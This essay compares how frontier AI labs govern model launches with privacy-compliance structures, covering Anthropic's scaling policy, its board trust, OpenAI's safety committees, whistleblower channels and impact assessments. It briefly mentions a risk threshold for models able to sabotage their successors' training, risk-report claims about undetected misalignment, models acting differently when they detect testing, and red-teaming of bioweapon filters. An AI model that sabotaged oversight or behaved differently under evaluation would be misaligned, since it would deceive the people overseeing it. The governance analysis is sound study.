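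Anthropic could have copied only parts of the data protection officer (DPO) role, since founders who want to keep control have good reason to leave out protection against dismissal when the law doesn't require it. The American model was also looser. Chief privacy officers in the United States usually had no legal independence and often reviewed products before launch. A member of management with a say over launches looks more like a chief privacy officer than a DPO. But a product-safety or export-control manager also fits that description, so the resemblance can't distinguish privacy's influence from that of compliance in general.

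The practical advantage of Anthropic's choice is that a co-founder whose approval is required can delay a launch, whereas colleagues can ignore an adviser. The disadvantage is that if an employee thinks an approval broke the policy, one of the people who receive such complaints is the person who gave the approval.

### Facebook's privacy committee

The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook dealt with that problem by barring Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive who controlled most of the company's votes, from firing its compliance officers. Facebook had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chose these directors, and only a supermajority could remove them. The privacy committee had to approve the appointment of the compliance officers, who ran the privacy program, and only the committee could remove them.

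The order also required Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy program met the order's terms, and every year that the company complied with the whole order. A false certification exposed them personally to civil and criminal penalties. An outside assessor checked the program and reported to the committee each quarter.

The RSP gives no committee control over the RSO's job and doesn't require the chief executive to certify compliance to a regulator. Anthropic's founders could have read the Facebook order before they started the company, so their policy's lack of these safeguards is some evidence that they didn't use the order as a model. The evidence is weak because hardly any company would expose its chief executive to personal criminal liability unless an agency insisted.

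These devices predate their use in privacy. Listed companies already had audit committees of independent directors who met the outside auditors, and their chief executives certified the accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley. The FTC in effect applied these financial reporting practices to personal data. A lab that now adopts a board committee and signed certifications may also be borrowing from financial reporting, without having looked at Facebook.

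Even Facebook's committee had limited power over products, because it oversaw the privacy program and did not vote on each launch. Two of the FTC's five commissioners dissented from the settlement, partly because they thought it did not change the company's incentive to collect data.

### A contested launch at OpenAI

If OpenAI's testers believe a new model is too dangerous to release and the product team disagrees, the case goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Its recommendation is not binding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a person he designates decides whether the model is safe enough, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

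The Safety and Security Committee sits above Altman, the chief executive, and can overrule him, while the Safety Advisory Group can only advise him. OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left that September when the board made it independent of management. It now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it would meet OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

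The committee's independence under pressure is uncertain. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals but worried that profit would influence people who held both roles. OpenAI has kept some foundation directors off the commercial board, including Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a nonvoting observer. Christiano's work on scaling policies had earlier helped shape Anthropic's first RSP, so his role in carrying governance ideas between the two labs is better documented than that of any privacy officer.

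Formal power can have little effect in practice, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. It fired Altman on November 17, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors objected, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto. Still, any committee that considers halting an important launch will remember what happened to those directors.

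In both the Facebook order and the California agreement, a public authority secured written commitments about a company's internal oversight. But the California agreement arose from OpenAI's plan to restructure itself and had nothing to do with personal data. It came 17 months after the board created the committee, so it can't explain why OpenAI set the committee up, though it can explain why the committee's powers are now harder to remove.

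### A contested launch at Anthropic

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a report on the risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Version 3.4 of the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Since both must approve, either can presumably block a launch. How freely an RSO could use that power depends on who can replace the RSO, which the policy doesn't specify.

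The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the directors, normally learn of a launch decision after it has been made. They must approve in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same danger. Requiring approval in that case is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument attractive. The trust can also ask for an outside review of a report.

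A board normally has authority over the chief executive whether or not a safety policy mentions it, so Anthropic's directors could presumably order Amodei to hold back a model, and could replace him if he refused. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for launch decisions to go to the board, and Anthropic's prospectus did not make clear who had the final say. Anthropic's trust mostly has the power to choose directors who might halt a release, whereas OpenAI's committee has written authority to halt one itself.

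Anthropic's most visible recent decision to hold back came from its chief executive. Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, November 30, 2026). The pause is good evidence that a lab's leadership can stop a launch when it wants to, but it doesn't show what would happen if the leadership wanted to proceed and the RSO or the board did not.

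### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic used corporate law to build its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company first became a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public mission and the interests of people affected by the company against shareholders' profits. Anthropic then created a special class of shares for the trust. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and use those shares to elect and remove directors. The trustees' power grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money.

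The trust now controls four of the seven seats on the board. One of its appointees is Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, praised his record in one of the world's most regulated industries. That suggests an interest in people who know how to bring a risky product to market under supervision, which drug companies have done for much longer than internet platforms.

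Other parties can limit the trust. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the founders kept 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, one of the trust's four seats goes to a "designated" director, and the board's nominating committee can refuse its consent if the trust nominates someone for that seat or removes the holder without cause. The committee can then put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

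The trust's four seats gave it a board majority on paper, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of them was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the corporate charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, and so could have cast the deciding vote in a dispute over their own launch decision. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the listing, so the rule may have changed.

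Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carried reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, called Anthropic's trust opaque and reported that it can stop company decisions. The trust's clearest power to stop a launch is that Anthropic needs its approval when citing competitors' conduct as justification. The trust agreement is not public, according to loops, so outsiders cannot check what else it allows.

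The trustees' backgrounds matter too, because they may have to judge a technical dispute. In October 2026 the trust added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). 凤凰网 listed his fellow trustees as Neil Shah, a global health specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic's description of the trust lists that field first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

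Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, proposed the Oversight Board, the panel that reviews whether Facebook was right to remove particular posts. Reports that he also advised Anthropic on its governance are plausible. If they are correct, he is the most direct link between the trust and the platforms, because he worked on both. Most claims of descent lack a named person who did. But it would take a first-hand account of what he contributed to show that he carried over any part of the design.

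Facebook put the Oversight Board's money in a separate trust to keep the company from using funding as leverage, and Anthropic also used a trust to keep some power out of its managers' hands. But Anthropic's trustees choose directors and normally have no part in individual decisions, while the Oversight Board hears appeals about individual decisions and elects no one to Facebook's board. Even if Feldman did help with Anthropic's trust, his involvement would be evidence of influence from trust and safety rather than privacy compliance, because the Oversight Board had no responsibility for how Facebook used personal data.

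### Three lines of defence

In 2024 an Anthropic employee named one template for the company's safety checks, the "three lines of defence" model that banks and insurers use to divide responsibility for risk. Staff who take risks in their daily work, such as traders and their managers, are the first line and must control those risks. Risk managers and compliance officers are the second line, and they set limits and challenge the traders. Internal auditors are the third line, and they examine everyone else's work and report to the board.

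In the Anthropic version, the board took the auditors' place, with help from the trust and outside partners. It would provide an independent view from people who had not developed or carried out the plans, and it would approve high-stakes decisions such as releasing a new frontier model. In the usual scheme, the board sits above all three lines and relies on auditors for information. A board that meets every few weeks cannot inspect test results as an audit department would. The Anthropic version also differs from version 3.4 of the RSP, under which the board usually hears about an approval afterwards.

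A critic quickly objected that the board was not independent. It then consisted of two executives, one investor and one other person, and Dario Amodei was involved in the plans he would be judging. The reply was that the trust would be entitled to choose a majority from November 2024. The critic pointed out that the trust had been slow to use its rights, since it could have appointed its first director in autumn 2023 but did not do so until May 2024. The trust has since filled more seats, which weakens the objection, but the vacancy in October 2026 shows that it still has some force.

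Under the model, the people who own the risk approve a launch, and compliance checks that the company follows its policy. The RSO does both, and a bank's regulator would probably want to know why. Anthropic partly makes up for this with regular internal reviews and a roughly annual check by an outside firm, but the outside check covers procedure, not whether the decisions were sound.

This is much better evidence about origins than a resemblance between job titles, because someone at Anthropic identified finance as the source. Many companies put their privacy officers in the second line of the same model, so a privacy office and an AI safety team can look alike because both follow the practices of bank risk departments.

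### Where the safety teams sit

Committees can review only the information they receive, and that depends on who employs the people doing the tests. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its teams. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a separate team promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and it dissolved the team in May 2024 after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Another team, AGI Readiness, advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Mission Alignment, a small team formed in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, lasted until early 2026.

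In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

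The case for putting safety inside research is that much of the work of making models safe happens during training, when researchers choose the data and the behavior they reward. A separate team may not see a model until it is expensive to change. Researchers are also more likely to listen to colleagues who understand the experiments and share the computing budget. Andrea Vallone's work on distressed users, for example, combined policy and training in one job.

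A safety leader who is independent of the executive in charge of capability can take disputes to higher management or the board. If one executive is responsible for both capability and safety, that person decides how much computing power each gets and whose work earns a promotion. The same person also settles disagreements between them, and a board committee may never hear about them. This reasoning also explains why data protection officers report directly to top management and why the three lines model includes independent auditors. It applies with more force when the product may endanger people who never agreed to use it.

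OpenAI's experience supports either side less than it might seem to. Superalignment was a distinct team, and OpenAI had publicly promised it resources, but Leike complained when he left that it had struggled to get computing power. Its separate name did not protect it, because it did not control the budget. The July 2026 merger is too recent to judge by its results. A lab can also do both, by keeping most safety researchers close to the models and giving a smaller group of reviewers a separate reporting line to the board.

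Companies have also organized privacy work both independently and within product teams. The GDPR requires data protection officers to be independent, while Microsoft's privacy program placed representatives in the product groups. An embedded safety team is therefore no stronger evidence of privacy's influence than an independent one. The most obvious explanation for OpenAI's current arrangement is its history as a research laboratory, where managing research has always been the main route to authority.

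### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches of the RSP looks the most like ordinary corporate compliance. The current version, which Anthropic released to staff in February 2026 and published on March 24, adds more ways to report a suspected breach and lets employees ask informally whether something might be one.

Anthropic employees can report under their own names or anonymously through a hotline run by NAVEX, an outside company that sells such services to employers in many industries. The RSO can receive reports, but the RSP now requires at least one other possible recipient, an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team is also involved. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and record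 its findings.

The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. It also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

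These provisions fix a weakness in an earlier arrangement. In 2024 reports went by default to the RSO, who was then McCandlish. An employee who didn't trust him could go to the board member in charge of such complaints, Daniela Amodei, who was the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee worried about Dario Amodei's conduct would therefore have had to complain to his sister or to McCandlish, a co-founder. When outsiders pointed this out, a staff member agreed to suggest adding another director as an option.

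The published policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, according to an analysis by AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic handles other misconduct, including violations of law, under policies that it had not made public. This split could cause trouble because an employee who sees something dangerous has to decide whether it breaks the RSP before knowing which channel to use, although the new informal inquiries should make that easier. AIWI also thought that outside research partners could probably use the RSP channel, which would matter because they may see things that employees miss.

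Little of this comes from privacy practice. The closer precedents are the accounting hotlines of Sarbanes-Oxley and the reporting systems in the sentencing guidelines. Anthropic's use of a standard hotline vendor and a team with "compliance" in its name also suggests that the practice came from general corporate compliance. The word "breach" is misleading here, because in data protection it usually means that someone has lost, leaked or stolen personal data. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours after it learns of such a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It does not require a hotline for employees who think their employer is breaking its own policy.

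This is one of the clearer cases of inheritance in the comparison, and the source was general corporate compliance. Anthropic did change who receives the reports. Sarbanes-Oxley puts the channel for accounting complaints under independent directors on the audit committee, whereas most reports under the RSP go first to executives, and the directors receive summaries. Anthropic has also had to maintain the accounting channel since its shares began trading in November 2026, so employees could have a more independent route for complaints about the books than about a dangerous model.

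### Established firms and start-ups

If privacy offices influenced safety governance, that influence should be easiest to find at Google, Meta and Microsoft. All three published or revised a frontier safety framework in February 2025, and none of those versions created a post like the RSO.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model came close to a dangerous capability, the plan for dealing with it went to one or more councils. These included DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which specialized in the risks of very capable AI, and the parent company's Google Trust & Compliance Council. An AI safety question could therefore reach a body that Google's privacy lawyers would recognize. But that body handled compliance as a whole, and the AGI Safety Council had no counterpart in privacy work.

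Microsoft fitted its framework into its existing corporate governance. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, reviewed a model's test results and a recommendation before deciding whether to deploy it. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversaw the process. Employees could raise concerns, anonymously if they wished, through reporting channels the company already had, whereas Anthropic had to build a hotline for its policy.

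At Meta, specialists from several disciplines assessed the risks, and senior leaders could require more tests or safeguards before approving a release. Meta is the most revealing case because it was still bound by the FTC's order. It had independent directors overseeing privacy, officers whom the chief executive could not fire, and a duty to review each new product. Its framework did not create a similar board committee or similarly protected officers for catastrophic risk, so even if people at Meta considered the privacy arrangements a good model for dangerous AI, they did not voluntarily extend the most demanding ones to it.

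The established firms handled frontier risk through existing councils, audits and reporting channels, while Anthropic and OpenAI created new bodies with their own powers. This difference fits the idea that a company's existing structure shapes the structures it creates next. It gives little support to the idea that privacy compliance in particular had an influence, because the established firms mostly reused general structures. The strongest sign of privacy's influence is Microsoft's hub-and-spoke model for responsible AI, which the company described four years before it published a framework for catastrophic risk.

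Age and size may explain the difference between established firms and start-ups better than privacy does. When Anthropic was small, a co-founder could personally oversee the RSP and receive complaints about it. The company now has an Integrity and Compliance team, an outside hotline, scheduled reports to the board and the legal duties of a listed company. If start-ups take on these features as they grow, the established firms look different mainly because they grew earlier.

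## The written assessment before a launch

The people who decide on a launch mostly work from documents others have written. In a privacy office, the standard document is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A frontier lab writes reports on what a model can do and how the lab has limited the danger. The GDPR sets out what a DPIA must contain, so if labs borrowed anything specific from privacy offices, it should be visible in these reports.

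### A data protection impact assessment

Suppose a hospital group wants software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Article 35 of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organization to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Some projects always need one, including automated profiling that leads to serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The hospital group would be using health records on a large scale, so it has to write a DPIA.

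The hospital's staff begin by describing the software, its purpose and the records it would use. They then ask whether the plan is necessary and proportionate. Texting every patient an appointment reminder might work just as well without profiling anyone, in which case the hospital should do that instead.

Next, the staff assess the risks to the patients rather than to the hospital. Records could leak, or receptionists could give the worst appointments to people the software has marked as unreliable. Finally, the staff list measures against these risks, such as deleting each prediction after the appointment and hiding the scores from receptionists.

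The hospital group must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of patients or their representatives. An organization can be fined for skipping the assessment or doing it incorrectly, according to Thomas Helbing's legal guide *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*. The group must also review its use of the data if the risk later changes. It has no general duty to publish the assessment.

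If the risk is still high despite the group's measures to reduce it, Article 36 requires the group to consult the regulator before it starts. This is the usual reading, which Helbing follows. Read literally, the article covers any project that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures", which is nearly every project that needs a DPIA. A regulator that thinks the plan would break the law has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for complex cases, and it can forbid the project.

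Impact assessments predate the DPIA. US law has required environmental impact statements for major federal projects since 1970, and governments began adapting the idea to privacy in the 1990s. Many fields therefore use a document that describes a project, predicts its harms and proposes remedies, so finding one at an AI lab is weak evidence of where the lab got the idea. More distinctive features of the DPIA are the test of necessity, the consultation of the people affected and the duty to go to a regulator.

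### Privacy review at Meta

A hospital might write a few DPIAs a year. Meta has to review far more projects, because the FTC's 2019 order covers every new or modified product. It has reported averaging more than a thousand reviews a month. According to Meta's published descriptions, a product team submits its plan, and a central group with specialists in engineering, law, security and policy decides what the team must change. Before launch, a technical check confirms that the engineers have built the required protections.

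The order required a fuller written statement for changes that posed a material risk, such as a product for children or one that used health data. The statement had to cover the data involved, what users would be told, the risks, and any safeguards the company had considered and rejected, with its reasons. The last item is unusually useful to a reviewer, since most assessments describe only the safeguards the company adopted. The compliance officers sent a quarterly report on the reviews to Mark Zuckerberg and the outside assessor.

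In May 2025 Allyn and Bond's NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* described internal plans to automate up to 90 percent of Meta's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, immediately receive a list of risks and requirements from an AI system, and then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping people for new or complex ones, but the documents NPR saw showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk-review organization and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

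Many of the more than a thousand reviews each month must concern trivial changes, and automating those reviews could give specialists more time for the rest. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the people who fill it in want to launch and may not recognize a privacy problem.

Frontier labs release only a few major models a year, so they have time to examine each one at length. But they change the products built around those models more often, for example by letting a model browse the web or remember past conversations. A lab that reviewed every such change would face much the same pressure as Meta to automate its reviews.

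### Assessing a frontier model

The hospital group can describe its software from the plans, but a lab often has to run experiments to find out what a new model can do, so its assessment starts with tests.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The framework covered severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reached the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to such harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development as well.

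*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two internal reports in OpenAI's framework. Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. They described the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, which the group used to judge how much risk would remain. For major releases, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each category and its reasons for going ahead.

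Anthropic's current RSP has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third concerns models with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth concerns automating research, especially AI research.

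Specialists at Anthropic assess these dangers in a Risk Report. They set out the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks and disclose noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report, such as the lapse that Constantin (2026) covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report.

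Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than at each launch, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. It writes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic finding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so staff may already be using it. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and the public version must disclose where the company has removed material.

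| | DPIA | Risk Report (RSP 3.4) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before a high-risk use of personal data | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Before major new models or significant changes in how they are used |
| Main question | Is the plan necessary and proportionate, and are the risks to people under control? | How much catastrophic risk remains, and do the benefits justify it? | Has the model crossed a threshold, and are the safeguards sufficient? |
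| People affected | Consulted where appropriate | No such step | No such step |
| If high risk remains | The organization must consult the regulator | The company decides and explains its reasons | The company decides |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions | Results and reasons for major releases |

The RSP's weighing of risks and benefits is the closest either framework comes to the DPIA's proportionality test. But it doesn't require Anthropic to ask whether a less capable model would be enough, as the hospital has to ask about text messages. Neither framework refers the hardest cases to an outside authority. The labs do promise to publish more than the GDPR requires. A company can meet its legal duty by writing a DPIA without publishing it, whereas a Risk Report is meant to persuade outsiders.

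### From safety levels to arguments

Anthropic's first RSP, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might give dangerous instructions but were hardly more useful for this than a search engine. A Level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4. Each level had its own protections, and the company committed to pausing if its models became more capable before it had the protections in place.

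In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, describes its origins. He developed the basic idea in 2023 with METR, formerly ARC Evals. They hoped companies would work harder on safeguards if missing their own published standards would embarrass them. They also wanted to try out practices that regulators might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal, although many readers assumed it was.

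Anthropic loosened the scheme in October 2024. "Safety level", which had also referred to the model, now referred only to a set of safeguards. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and the thresholds because the science was too immature to support one. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching it.

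On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its Level 3 security had to stop. It activated Level 3 protections later that month. The company said the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from an employee stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic met a standard it had just relaxed. Karnofsky adds that people had disagreed about what the old standard required, and that some believed it required preventing theft of the weights even by skilled employees with authorized access to them.

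Version 3, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic gave three main reasons for it. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the protections that the higher levels required. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

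Karnofsky's argument is more about incentives. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop development, perhaps for years, and he felt this distorted the company's judgment of the risks. He also worried that staff would work to satisfy the letter of a rule they thought unreasonable and forget its purpose.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For future dangers, it mostly replaces lists of controls with a recommendation that companies make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. It also introduces Risk Reports and a "roadmap" of public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports the outcome of one such goal. In February 2026 the company set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 for finding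 ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty program. Anthropic chose to compare an automated system with bounties run between April and September, and in October it reported its own judgment that the system had met the goal early.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They argued that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk would cause less alarm than breaking a promise. They also argued that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they noted that the old promise had never been absolute. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version extended this to cases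 where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They ended up more positive because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

The incentive argument is the strongest one for the rewrite, but it also implies that if people at Anthropic might shade their judgment to avoid declaring a fixed threshold, they might shade an argument for safety too. Outsiders would find that harder to detect, because it takes an expert with access to the evidence to see that a long argument is weak, while anyone can notice that a company has released a model without a control it promised.

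The threshold for automated research shows how much judgment these assessments require. It depends on whether progress in AI has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared in a stock market filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated November 9, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Outside reviewers had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

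Anthropic's declaration gives some support to Karnofsky, since the company admitted to reaching a threshold once doing so had lighter consequences. But it was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave its lawyers their own reasons to disclose. Later that month, Eadicicco reported a pause in releases that the policy no longer required.

### Biosafety, aircraft and safety cases

Anthropic has said that it based the RSP's safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Scientists can work at an open bench at the lowest biosafety level, but at the highest, which is for viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed cabinets or pressurized suits. When Anthropic announced the policy, it also compared its approach to pre-market testing of cars and aircraft.

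The biosafety comparison helps explain why fixed levels proved difficult. A laboratory usually knows which virus it will handle and can build the right room first, whereas an AI lab discovers how dangerous its model is during or after training, through tests that may give no clear answer.

Anthropic's third acknowledged model was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write them. Anthropic says in its record of changes to the RSP that safety cases inspired the way the 2024 version judged capabilities and safeguards. Their influence is clear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its section on misaligned models is organized around eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Four narrower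 claims, each with its own evidence, support it. The section also lists ways the argument might be wrong, such as models behaving differently because they detect that they are being tested.

A DPIA goes through a set of required topics, and an author can cover all of them without arguing that the project is safe. OpenAI also adopted safety cases in 2026, and earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework used the term.

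All this is fairly strong evidence that the RSP did not descend from privacy assessments. The acknowledged influences are recognizable in the documents, first in the numbered levels and later in the numbered claims, but the distinctive parts of a DPIA are not. Karnofsky's account also traces the policy to a named person and organization, neither of which came from privacy work. Still, companies choose which influences to mention, and a lab would probably rather compare itself to a high-containment laboratory than to a GDPR form. Some of the people who commented on drafts may also have written DPIAs in earlier jobs.

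The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, with a scorecard that rated models from low to critical risk. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. Anthropic is crediting itself, and OpenAI had announced its preparedness team in October 2023, so some of the work may have been independent. But Williams and Freund also write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and a direct competitor's recent document is a more obvious template than a European data protection form.

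### Whether privacy paperwork protected anyone

Labs could repeat the DPIA's failures even if they didn't copy it. The main worry is symbolic compliance, or having the offices and documents that signal obedience to a rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

The idea comes largely from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on employment discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to show they were complying. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organizations to trace how employers responded. Many created equal-opportunity offices and rules, which were visible to outsiders and left managers with much of their old discretion.

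Courts then began to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges became more likely over time to make this inference without examining whether the structures worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity. Companies decide what compliance with a vague law looks like, personnel managers and lawyers spread the design, and courts eventually adopt it as the meaning of the law. The study examined judges' reasoning, so it can't show how much discrimination the structures prevented or concealed.

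The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), he interviewed scores of technology workers and studied internal company documents. He found that many privacy staff sincerely believed in their work, but their companies had limited them to tasks that didn't threaten data collection. Assessments became checklists, and engineers often treated privacy as a matter of security or giving users notice. A company could therefore complete an impact assessment correctly without making its product any less intrusive.

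Bamberger and Mulligan had reached a more favorable conclusion. The nine chief privacy officers they interviewed for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* described a job that went well beyond following rules. They tried to anticipate what customers would expect and took part in product decisions. Vague standards helped them, because a company that couldn't be sure what the FTC would punish had reason to listen to an expert. Laws that forced companies to announce data breaches also helped, by making executives afraid of the publicity.

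The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different interviewees. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed people whose peers considered them the best in the field, and who had good reason to describe their own influence generously. Waldman also interviewed engineers and other lower-level staff, and found that the chief privacy officers' ambitions often hadn't reached them. A company can have an impressive privacy officer and engineers who ignore her. Waldman's interviewees weren't a random sample either.

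None of this research compares harm to users at companies with strong and weak privacy programs, so it doesn't show how many people the paperwork protected. In at least one case, it failed conspicuously. Facebook was already under an earlier FTC order, with regular outside assessments, when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of its users. An assessment covering 2015 to 2017 still found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively.

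### Scoring the frontier safety frameworks

The most detailed evidence on whether safety frameworks have the same weakness comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

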